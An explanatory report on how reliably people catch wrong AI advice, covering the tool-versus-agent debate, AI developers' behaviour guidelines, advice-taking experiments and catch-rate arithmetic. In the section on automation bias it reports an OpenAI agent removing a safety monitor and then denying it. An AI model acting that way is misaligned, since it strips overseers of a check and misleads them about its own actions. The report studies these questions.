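# How well people screen AI advice before acting on it

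## What does it mean for a reader to stand between AI advice and harm?

People screen AI advice when they sort the bad from the good before acting on it. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude can recommend a drug dose, draft a letter to a landlord or propose a line of code, but none of these does any harm until somebody takes the dose, sends the letter or runs the code. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions itself, such as running commands or sending messages, so it can delete the wrong folder without anyone reading the command first.

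People often assume that text from an AI is safer than an action by an AI, because a person has to read the text and choose to act on it. A company that believes this can let a model answer questions on subjects where it would not let the same model act, and can spend most of its testing on agents. Some text harms the reader directly, as when a chatbot answers a desperate person cruelly, and the chance to decide whether to act on it gives no protection. For most advice, though, the assumption is plausible. How much protection readers provide depends on how often they reject bad advice, which researchers can measure.

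Many agents pause at a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve one action before it runs. That person stands between the agent and harm, just as a reader stands between AI advice and harm. It isn't obvious in advance whether people pay more attention when reading advice or when reading a request to proceed.

### An AI that only advises

The idea is older than today's chatbots. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of a small organization (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that studied the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky objected, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both would work out which action best serves some goal. The agent would then carry out the action, while the tool would show it to a person,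 with its likely results and some alternatives, and let them decide. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes better than most drivers can but leaves the driving to them. Karnofsky argued that an advanced AI built this way would be much safer than an agent and might well be what developers would build anyway.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied that summer that the tool was not an easy solution. A driver can take in a whole route at a glance, but a plan from a system far cleverer than its user could have more consequences than anyone could read through. The program would have to choose which ones to show, and choosing well requires understanding what people care about, which was the hard problem to begin with. This casts doubt on whether a reader could judge the advice. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, raised a different objection in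 *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). People who must approve every step are slow and expensive, and a system that can act learns better because it can also choose its own data and experiments. For both reasons, Branwen expected competition to favor agents, so people would remove the reader even if the reader could judge the advice.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Companies now sell both tools and agents, often with the same model inside. Anthropic offers Claude as a chat app, as a browser extension that fills in forms, and as Claude Code, which carries out multistep programming tasks from a developer's command line. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 21, 2026), which lists Karnofsky among its authors, describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave across these products. Anthropic also uses the document in training.

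In the constitution, Askell and colleagues rank harms partly by how they come about. They generally consider harms that the AI causes directly worse than facilitated harms, which occur through "the free actions of a third party" who used the AI's help. They compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who later breaks into a house. They consider the first locksmith more culpable, though the teacher may also have done wrong.

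In a companion example, a financial adviser is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unasked than for doing so on the client's instructions. The two versions differ in who had the idea, but the adviser moves the money in both, so the example doesn't support the view that giving advice is safer than taking action. It is relevant to permission prompts, where a person authorizes an action that the machine then takes.

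In the constitution's sentence, "third party" means whoever takes the AI's help and does the damage. In the rest of this report, it means someone affected by an AI's output who neither asked for it nor reads it, such as the owner of the burgled house.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to weigh a possible harm partly by whether Claude would be the proximate cause, doing the damage itself rather than assisting a human who did. They add that being a distal cause isn't good either. They list separately the probability of harm, its severity (including whether anyone can undo it), the number of people affected, consent, the vulnerability of those involved, and how much difference Claude's help makes when the information is freely available.

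Probability is listed separately from proximate cause. If readers do stop some harmful advice, the harm becomes less likely, and the discount for that belongs under probability. A further discount for proximate cause needs a different justification, presumably a moral one. A designer who halves the estimated risk because readers will catch half the errors, then lowers it again because a human performed the final act, may be counting the readers' screening twice.

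OpenAI comes closer to claiming outright that a reader prevents harm. Its equivalent document, the Model Spec, publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. In the October 27, 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) sorted the risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. In an execution error, the model understands the task but gets it wrong, and the company's first example is an incorrect medication dose. OpenAI listed several things that can reduce the impact of such errors, including expressing uncertainty, "controlling side effects" and giving users the information they need to make their own informed decisions. So it treats the informed user as a safeguard against the model's mistakes, but it gave no figure for how effective that safeguard is.

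The guidance on side effects is mostly for agents. Under the same edition, they should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes this guidance as considerations for the model to balance against finishing the job quickly: avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the objective, and reducing bad surprises. No comparable guidance covers answers that lead a person to do something irreversible, such as swallowing a pill.

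OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a response to models that are smarter and "take more consequential actions in the world". The company has regrouped the rules around five values, including harm minimization and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimization includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

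In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which nobody outside the company can override, to the user level, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted the change but relayed a Claude model's opinion that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already authorize. At least on paper, the change leaves users more responsible for guarding against side effects.

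In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec, OpenAI wants a model giving advice to point out consequences the person may have overlooked, help them reflect, and then leave the decision to them. Its example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. Respect for people's freedom to choose is enough to justify this rule even if they choose badly, so the rule isn't evidence that they choose well.

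### Blame and prevention

Somebody who defends AI advice by pointing out that a human chose to follow it may be making a moral claim, that the person who acts shares the blame, or an empirical one, that the person stops some of the harm. The two are easy to confuse because the fact that a human took the last step seems to support both. This report tests only the empirical claim.

A lockpicking student who burgles a house bears most of the blame for it, so the moral claim holds. But that student is useless as a check on harmful output, because a burglar has no reason to reject a lesson that works. Teaching the class is still much less dangerous than breaking in, since most students never burgle anyone. That protection comes from the students' good intentions rather than from their checking the lesson for errors.

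If a patient asks a chatbot about a painkiller and gets a dose ten times too high, few people would blame the patient much for believing it. The patient might still prevent the harm, since they have every reason to avoid an overdose and may have the packet's leaflet at hand. Whether patients do so is a question about behavior, and it is separate from their share of the blame, which would be equally small whether 5 patients in 100 checked the leaflet or 95 did.

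Askell and colleagues observe that when a user lies about who they are to get help, most people would shift at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm onto the user. That seems right, but the shift is purely moral and doesn't reduce the harm to the victim.

The distinction also limits what we can learn from a catch rate. Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec lists three sources of risk: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. A reader is a plausible safeguard against the model's own failures, which the reader didn't want, but not against harmful instructions the reader gave as the user. Manipulation is harder to place. Someone who plants false text on a web page for a chatbot to repeat has written it to deceive people, so a reader who is good at spotting honest mistakes may be much worse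 at catching it. Mowshowitz would have kept OpenAI's older separation of misaligned goals from execution errors, which has some merit for screening because output from a system pursuing the wrong objective might tend to look convincing, while a slip in a calculation has no such tendency.

### Notice, judge, refrain

To prevent harm from bad advice, even a well-intentioned reader must notice that something may be wrong, judge correctly whether there is a problem, and then refrain from acting. A reader who fails at any of these steps can still act on the advice.

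The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that the person does not act on. If careful checking is the only thing that stops people from acting, the catch rate is the product of the success rates at the three steps. Suppose a reader notices half of the harmful outputs, correctly judges 80% of those to be harmful, and holds back on 90% of the ones judged harmful. The catch rate is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. Holding back on every output judged harmful would raise it only to 40%, while noticing every harmful output would double it to 72%.

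Wrong AI advice is hard to notice partly because nothing marks it as wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. The second part covers the radiologist who misses a tumor because the software drew no box around it, and the person who reads a tidy summary of a contract and never wonders about the clause it left out. In both cases, the output contains no false statement to catch. Machines can also mislead people about what they have done. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions that OpenAI had disclosed the week before that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anyone relying on the agent's written account would have needed some other reason to check whether the monitor was still in place.

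How well a reader can judge AI advice depends on the time, effort and knowledge needed to check it before acting. Checking the dose of a common painkiller takes a minute with the leaflet. Checking an argument about tax law may mean paying a professional. Code is awkward because the people who most want a program written for them are often the least able to read it. Askell and colleagues accept this reliance if the person would endorse it on reflection, since someone who asks for code might not want to learn how to write it. That is a reasonable thing to want from an assistant, but it means that a satisfied user may be unable to tell a good program from a harmful one on their own without first learning to program.

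Readers can fail to hold back even when they know better. Someone may see that sending an angry email is a bad idea and send it anyway. An employee may distrust a figure but use it because the deadline is in ten minutes and nobody has a better number. More warnings from the system won't help these people much, since they already know the risk.

Overreliance is following an AI's output when it is wrong. It is easily confused with automation bias, which is one possible explanation for that behavior. A nurse who checks an AI's incorrect dose against an outdated table, finds that the two agree and gives the dose has overrelied on the AI despite checking conscientiously. Preventing that error would take an updated table rather than better checking habits. The share of wrong outputs that people follow is a direct measure of overreliance, and it equals 100% minus the catch rate. To attribute overreliance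 to automation bias, researchers must also show that people skipped checks they could have made.

All of this assumes that someone reads the output. But businesses also run Claude in automated pipelines with no human user, as Askell and colleagues note. Similarly, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that some developers pass a model's output straight to another program, and that the model has no way to determine whether there is an end user behind the developer or what that user sees. The catch rate for such output is zero unless the receiving software has its own checks, and the model rarely has information about safeguards outside it, as OpenAI wrote in March 2026.

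### How much harm gets through

The harm that reaches the world is the product of four quantities:

**harm that gets through = number of outputs × share harmful × (1 − catch rate) × severity**

Severity is the average damage that one harmful output does if somebody acts on it. An invented example shows how much the total harm also depends on the share of harmful outputs that readers catch. An AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful and equally severe. If a machine executes every output, all 20 take effect. If people read the outputs first, 16 take effect when they catch 20% of the harmful ones, and 2 take effect when they catch 90%. Both groups of readers chose freely whether to act, so judging them by that alone would give them equal credit. But the first group removed only a fifth of the harm, less than the developer could have removed by lowering the share of harmful outputs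 from 2% to 1.5%. The second group removed as much harm as a tenfold reduction in that share would have.

The other factors can change at the same time. An agent that works through the night may produce many more outputs than a person could read, so replacing the reader can raise the first number as well as lower the catch rate. A reader who acts on bad advice but notices and reverses it an hour later has missed the error by the definition above, but has kept the severity low. Slow human action has this advantage in some settings, and a study that stops at the moment of decision won't measure this benefit.

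The least realistic assumption in the example is that all the harmful outputs are equally severe. Suppose instead that 18 of the 20 would cost $100 each and the other two $10,000 each, for a total of $21,800. A reader who catches the 18 smaller errors but misses the two larger ones has a catch rate of 90%, yet about 92% of the damage ($20,000) still occurs. A reader who catches only the two larger errors has a catch rate of 10% but prevents that $20,000 of damage. Which reader real people more closely resemble is an empirical question. People may check more carefully when the stakes are high, but serious errors can also be harder to notice.

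Anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by never taking advice, so the catch rate also has to be reported with the wrongful rejection rate, which is the share of good outputs that the person does not act on. A reader who rejects good advice loses its benefit. Askell and colleagues insist that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe, and the same is true of turning down correct medical information. Screening therefore means stopping a larger share of bad outputs than of good ones, so that the catch rate exceeds the wrongful rejection rate.

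When harmful outputs are rare, even a low rate of wrongful rejection means rejecting a lot of good advice. Suppose the reader with the 90% catch rate also rejects 5% of the 980 good outputs. That reader makes 18 correct rejections and 49 wrong ones, so nearly three quarters of the rejections are false alarms. A reader who is wrong that often and has a job to finish might start to ignore their suspicions.

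### Ignoring advice is not checking it

People leave a good deal of advice unused for reasons unrelated to its quality. They forget it, run out of time, can't afford it or lose interest. This inertia looks like caution to an outside observer, and it does reduce harm.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 pieces of advice, 20 of them harmful, and a person ignores a quarter of the harmful advice and a quarter of the good. The person then acts on 15 harmful pieces and 735 good ones, so harm and benefit both fall by 25%. The harmful share of the advice acted on is still 2% (15 of 750). The catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate are both 25%, so this person isn't screening the advice. The effect on safety and usefulness is the same as if an AI agent skipped a quarter of its tasks at random.

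The table compares this person with the two earlier readers, using a wrongful rejection rate of 5% for each reader. All the figures are invented.

| Who or what stands between output and effect | Harmful outputs that take effect | Good outputs that take effect | Harmful share of what takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; a machine executes everything | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |
| A person who ignores a quarter of everything | 15 | 735 | 2.0% |
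| A reader with a 20% catch rate | 16 | 931 | 1.7% |
| A reader with a 90% catch rate | 2 | 931 | 0.2% |

The forgetful person, who ignores a quarter of all outputs, prevents 5 harms, one more than the weak reader, but loses 245 good outputs compared with the weak reader's 49. If the only aim is to reduce harm and the benefits don't matter, using the AI less is an easier way to do it.

In practice, people fail to act on harmful advice both because they forget it and because they judge it to be bad, and counting the two together can make their judgment look better than it is. For example, a person might forget a quarter of all advice and, of the rest, correctly reject 20% of the harmful outputs and none of the good ones. Forgetting stops 25% of the harmful outputs, and checking stops a fifth of the remaining 75%, which is another 15%. The measured catch rate is therefore 40%, twice the rate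 at which the person rejects harmful advice they remember. The wrongful rejection rate, 25%, reveals the problem because it shows how often the person fails to act on advice for reasons other than its being bad. A researcher who has both rates can recover the 20% by dividing the 15-point difference between them by the 75% of advice that the person didn't forget.

The calculation is that simple only because this imaginary person never mistakes good advice for bad. Real people do, so a researcher needs to ask them why they didn't act on the advice, or design the experiment so that forgetting and lack of time can't affect the result. A study that gives people only bad advice can't separate those who judged the advice to be bad from those who didn't act for other reasons. Neither can a study that reports only the weight on advice, which is how far people move toward an adviser's answer, unless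 it compares good advice with bad. If 60% of users in a survey report having followed a chatbot's suggestion, the other 40% didn't necessarily judge the suggestion to be bad, since some may have meant to follow it but not got round to it.

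## Do people discount AI advice or act on it?

Psychologists studied how people use advice for decades before chatbots existed, and they often found that people who hear a second opinion tend to stay fairly close to their own. If people treated a chatbot's advice the same way, a lot of bad advice would have much less influence on what they did.

### Moving part of the way

In the standard experiment, which researchers call a judge-advisor system, a participant (the judge) answers a question with a number, sees an adviser's number for the same question, and then gives a final answer. The weight on advice comes from those three numbers:

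**weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

A judge who ignores the adviser has a weight of 0, and one who adopts the adviser's number has a weight of 1. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives the example of a judge who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then hears 1830 from an adviser. If the judge settles on 1885, the judge has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the adviser, a weight of about 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so moving about halfway would have been better.

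The average weight on advice in Yaniv's first experiment was also 0.27. Thirty undergraduates answered 15 questions about historical dates and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Their advisers were other students who were about as accurate as they were, so giving both answers equal weight would have been reasonable. In an earlier experiment with a different task, Harvey and Fischer found that people moved 20–30% of the way toward the advice. Later studies put the average somewhat higher, at around 40%.

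Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. People with few reasons of their own should therefore give advice more weight, and the less accurate half of the students did. They gave it a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the more accurate half.

A second experiment, with 48 participants, varied how far the advice was from participants' first guesses. Better-informed participants gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their guess and 0.17 to advice far from it. Less-informed participants gave weights of 0.44 and 0.49, so they did not discount distant advice more than close advice. This is a concern for chatbots, since people often ask them about things they don't know.

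Discounting counts as screening only if people discount bad advice more than good advice. Yaniv's third experiment comes closest to measuring this. For each of 76 participants, a computer made up advice by moving the participant's first guess up or down by a fixed number of years, so that half of the advice pointed toward the truth and half away from it.

On average across near and distant advice, participants screened only slightly. The better-informed gave a weight of 0.31 to helpful advice and 0.23 to misleading advice, while the less informed gave 0.37 and 0.32. When the advice was far from their first guess, the less informed gave more weight to misleading advice (0.34) than to helpful advice (0.29).

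An average can also hide what individuals do. In Yaniv's first experiment, 58% of the answers had a weight of about 0.3 or less, while 22% had a weight of 0.7 or more. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 conference paper by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, pooled more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies and treated each as a choice to decline the advice, adopt it outright or compromise. Compromise was the most common choice overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

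Much of a chatbot's advice, such as a suggestion to resign from a job, can only be followed or rejected. In the date experiments, people could move their estimates partway toward the adviser's, so the results don't show whether they would follow advice that allows no compromise.

The laboratory studies also make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. A parent who asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child may have no figure in mind. I expect less discounting in such cases than in the laboratory, because the parent has no first estimate to defend.

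People may rely more on advice when a mistake would be more serious. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, trained people to different levels on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others, then withdrew feedback and offered advice. Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which the researchers interpreted as a wish to share responsibility for a possible error. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to reject help completely. Relying more on an adviser when the stakes are high is sensible if the adviser is good, but protecting against a bad adviser would require relying on them less.

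### After the machine makes a mistake

The advisers in Yaniv's experiments were people. Research on computer advice seemed at first to show even more resistance. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted the class percentile that real students had achieved. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately.

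Some participants watched 15 of the model's forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Others made 15 forecasts of their own, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

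Dietvorst and colleagues attribute algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on algorithms, to how quickly people lose confidence in a machine after seeing it err. For example, a driver may stop using a GPS after it picks a slow route, but keep trusting their own judgment after choosing the same route themselves.

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This held when they made estimates about an image and when they forecast the popularity of songs and romantic attraction between people. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professionals with experience in forecasting, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less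 accurate as a result.

The two results conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues themselves expected people to trust an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. What people know about a machine's record also seems to matter in medicine. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalyzed data that other researchers had read as showing a general preference for human providers. People preferred the human only when they believed the two had performed equally well, and they preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better.

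Algorithm aversion is a weak safeguard against bad advice. The model in the 2015 studies outperformed the human forecasters, so people who abandoned it were mostly turning down good forecasts. They also rejected the model for all ten rounds instead of picking out its errors. They became wary only after seeing the right answer 15 times in a row, which rarely happens with a chatbot. Someone who accepts bad advice about a lease may not find out until they try to move out, and may then blame the landlord rather than the advice.

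### Chatbots against human advisers

In newer experiments that compare advice from chatbots and people, participants seem more inclined to favor the chatbot's advice than to discount it. In the working paper *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024, revised February 2026), Fu and Hanaki asked 87 students at the University of Osaka to read 30 Japanese news articles written by people, by an early language model called GPT-2, or partly by each. The students estimated what percentage of each article was human-written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student, and then revised their own.

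Participants gave advice from other students a weight of 0.326, close to what the older research would predict, and gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.592. The extra trust came far more from the label than from the quality of the advice, since the two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate. ChatGPT scored 0.721 and the students 0.719 on a scale where 1 is perfect and answering "50%" every time earns 0.603.

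In 2025 Fu and Hanaki repeated the experiment with 133 more students and added advice from linguists. Students now gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.505, close to the 0.551 they gave the linguists' and well above the 0.322 they gave advice from students in the earlier sessions. The fall in ChatGPT's weight since the first round may reflect changing beliefs about how well AI can spot AI-written text, but the participants were different people and the researchers had also moved a questionnaire ahead of the task.

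The linguists' estimates were the least accurate, at 0.692. They had no financial incentive to be accurate, so this doesn't fairly test linguists' ability, but students still gave the most weight that year to the worst advice because of who had supplied it. Fu and Hanaki also found a drawback to trusting ChatGPT. When the advice was poor, students were less likely to improve their answers if it came from ChatGPT than if it came from a peer. When the advice was good, they were more likely to improve them if it came from ChatGPT.

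In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) had 48 people answer 20 multiple-choice questions about surviving in the wilderness, with help over a messaging app. Half believed their assistant was a chatbot and half believed it was a researcher, but a person played both roles from the same script. On half of the questions, the assistant was supposed to contradict the participant's answer, whether or not it was right. Participants complied with the supposed chatbot 64% of the time and with the supposed human 31% of the time.

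The messages give some idea of why. People who thought they were talking to a human sent 75 messages justifying their answers and 61 expressing doubt, compared with 4 and 15 in the chatbot group, where people also replied faster. They seem to have argued less with the machine. Some of that may be pride, since it is more embarrassing to abandon an answer in front of a researcher than in front of a program. People using a real chatbot alone would also be free of that embarrassment.

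Neither study is large, and the participants had little at stake. Still, the studies show that the old figure of 20–30%, which was measured on advice between people, is a poor guide to how people treat a chatbot's advice.

### The UK trial

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied the question outside the laboratory. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025 they recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults and had each one talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used chatbot models.

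Participants first chose health, careers or relationships as their subject. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. In eight groups the model gave advice on a personal problem, under instructions that varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for concrete steps, and included information about the participant. The ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants came back and reported whether they had followed the advice.

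Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said yes, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the model personal information raised the share who said yes from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two instructions made no clear difference.

To measure the stakes, Luettgau and colleagues had a language model rate the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take to carry out. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and more than 60% of the time even in the highest categories. They followed advice most often when their problem was of middling severity, but 62% of those who called their problem very severe still said they had done what the chatbot suggested.

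Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't rely less on AI when more is at stake, and that developers therefore need strong safeguards instead of trusting users' discretion. The conclusion may well be right, but the trial can't establish it, because participants had almost no bad advice to reject. A second model checked every message before participants saw it, and the system replaced any that the model flagged as harmful. A careful person would act on good advice about a serious problem, so the results could have looked the same even if every participant had checked every suggestion thoroughly.

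So the trial measures whether people follow advice, not how well they screen it. The 24.4% who didn't follow the advice roughly indicate the wrongful rejection rate for ordinary personal advice, though that figure also includes people who didn't act out of inertia. The trial has no catch rate to compare it with.

The researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged that 0.09% of everything the model wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. If those 22 had followed harmful advice as readily as the others followed good advice, about 17 of them would have acted on it. Nobody knows whether they would have, and 22 people are too few to reliably estimate how often people catch harmful advice anyway. Experiments that deliberately plant wrong answers are a much better way to measure this.

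Harmful advice can be hard to recognize, even for professionals. Luettgau and colleagues trained the filter on answers that clinicians, career coaches and counselors had rated for harm. Agreement between the raters was only 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the subject, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Recognizing harm is harder for someone with a sore back who gets a plausible answer on their phone, because the professionals could take their time and knew they were looking for harm.

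There are other reasons not to read the 75.6% figure too literally. It is based on self-reports, and some people may have misremembered what they did or wanted to please the researchers. A single yes also covered a whole 20-minute conversation, so someone who tried one suggestion and ignored the rest could truthfully answer yes.

Even in the control group, where people discussed hobbies, GPT-4o gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, and 59.5% of people later said they had followed it. The 16-point gap therefore compares advice about problems with advice about hobbies. It doesn't measure how much the chatbot changed anyone's behavior, since some people would presumably have updated their résumé or called their sister without the advice.

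The lack of any relationship between the stakes and whether people followed the advice is still informative, because it gives no sign that people were warier when a mistake would be more serious. Harvey and Fischer didn't find that extra wariness among their experienced judges either. The stakes measure included the time needed to carry out the advice, and people usually fail to get around to time-consuming advice, so greater motivation may have made up for the greater effort. The trial has the least evidence on high-stakes problems, where it would be most valuable, because most participants brought fairly low-stakes ones.

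Regular chatbot users were somewhat more likely than newcomers to follow the advice. They may be too trusting, or they may have learned to ask questions that get usable answers. Younger people and religious believers were also somewhat more likely to follow the advice.

### When the advice sounds wrong

In the UK trial, participants who found the advice more surprising were more likely to follow it. This gives little support to the idea that people who don't check advice might still resist suggestions that sound odd. A survey experiment in the United States suggests that they do resist them.

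Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 adults conversations between a fictional patient and one of three advisers: a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. In one conversation the patient wanted to lower their cholesterol, and in another they had chest discomfort and wondered whether to go to the emergency room. Each participant saw either intuitive or counterintuitive advice, both written to be accurate. For chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

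Participants rated intuitive advice as more credible than counterintuitive advice, at 3.46 against 3.12 on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest discomfort, so people were more suspicious of counterintuitive advice when the danger was greater. They also rated the human nurse's advice (3.53) above ChatGPT's (3.21) and the AI nurse's (3.13), but the gap between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was about the same for all three.

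The advice that people marked down was correct, so anyone who rejected it would have been wrong to do so. Their reaction therefore only resembles the wariness missing from the UK trial. The same instinct would presumably stop some bad advice that sounds strange but let through bad advice that sounds sensible, and chatbots are good at sounding sensible. In the chest discomfort example, the intuitive advice was also the cautious advice, so participants may have preferred it because it was safer rather than because it was familiar.

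Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether the patient should take the advice, but no one in the experiment had to act on it. On a scale where 4 meant "definitely yes", the counterintuitive version averaged 3.12 and the intuitive version averaged 3.40. A difference of that size might lead to a few more visits to a doctor, but it is too small to suggest that people would generally reject counterintuitive advice.

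The two findings may not conflict. When people discuss their careers, "surprising" advice can mean advice they hadn't thought of, which would be more useful to them than advice they had. Counterintuitive medical advice contradicts something the reader already believes, and people could easily welcome new ideas but resist contradiction. The people in the UK could also ask the chatbot to explain its advice, which people reading a finished conversation can't do. And since Luettgau and colleagues didn't control how surprising the advice was, the surprising advice may have been worth following for some other reason.

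If that reading is right, readers will resist bad advice least when they have no expectations for it to violate. Yaniv found the same weakness in the less informed students, who hardly discounted advice that was far from their own estimates.

### Advice in everyday use

Outside experiments, large numbers of people ask AI for advice. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. Landrum and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Finding out what people do with the answers is much harder than counting how many ask.

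Surveys in 2025 and 2026 asked people who had used AI for health questions whether they then saw a clinician. A visit gives the clinician a chance to catch errors in the advice, but whether people go is an imperfect measure of whether they screen it. Chatbots often tell people to see a doctor, so someone who makes an appointment may be following the advice rather than checking it, and someone who stays home may be ignoring it. Others stay home because they feel better or can't afford to go.

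A survey can estimate how many people rely on AI without a professional's opinion, and so have only their own judgment to protect them. But it also can't show whether the chatbot was right, so measuring how good that judgment is requires a test with known answers, such as the Oxford trial in which people used chatbots to make medical decisions.

People who rely least on doctors may also be unusually trusting of some medical AI. Landrum and colleagues found that people who were skeptical of doctors and confident in managing their own health tended to rate an AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18), and there was no such tendency for ChatGPT.

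Conversation logs don't rely on users remembering what they did. In early 2026 Anthropic published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude that looked for signs of the model distorting what users believed, valued or did. The researchers found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They also found users who had acted on what Claude wrote, including some who sent messages it had drafted and later said they regretted it.

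These users had read the text and could have changed it but sent it anyway, so the study shows that reading first doesn't always prevent harm. It can't show how often reading fails to prevent harm, because most people who act on a chatbot's advice have no reason to return and report it, and neither do people who read a draft and decide not to send it. The rate of one in a thousand measures how often conversations show a worrying pattern, not how often users act on bad advice.

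A case report is more vivid but even weaker evidence of how often people act on AI advice. In 2025 physicians described a man who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online, and he was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. The physicians never saw his conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what answer he got or whether it included a warning.

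The man who took bromide after asking ChatGPT had three months to look up what it does, which would have taken a few minutes. His case shows that a person can keep acting on a dangerous idea for a long time even when it is easy to check and they are the one at risk. But physicians only see the people who didn't catch the danger, so the case report can't show how often this happens. It would be the same if a thousand others had asked ChatGPT the same question and all of them had looked up bromide before buying any.

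## How often do ordinary users reject AI advice that is wrong?

Several experiments since 2024 have tested how people respond to AI answers that the researchers knew to be wrong.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

The fullest measurements come from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that prompt a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

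Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked, or ignore it, before answering a puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, each with a short explanation. Participants didn't know that about half of its answers were wrong.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 238 of whom could use the chatbot. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They therefore screened the answers to some extent, rejecting 20.2% of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and 7.3% of the right ones (the wrongful rejection rate).

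Across all three experiments, people accepted 73.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers that they saw. They rejected 19.7% and answered correctly, and rejected the other 7.1% but still answered wrongly. The combined 26.8%, not the 19.7%, is comparable to the 20.2% from the first experiment, which includes everyone who rejected a wrong answer, whatever they wrote instead. The pooled rate is higher partly because the third experiment paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle how they had done.

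| Group in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Catch rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −4.9 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 7.6 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 34.5 |

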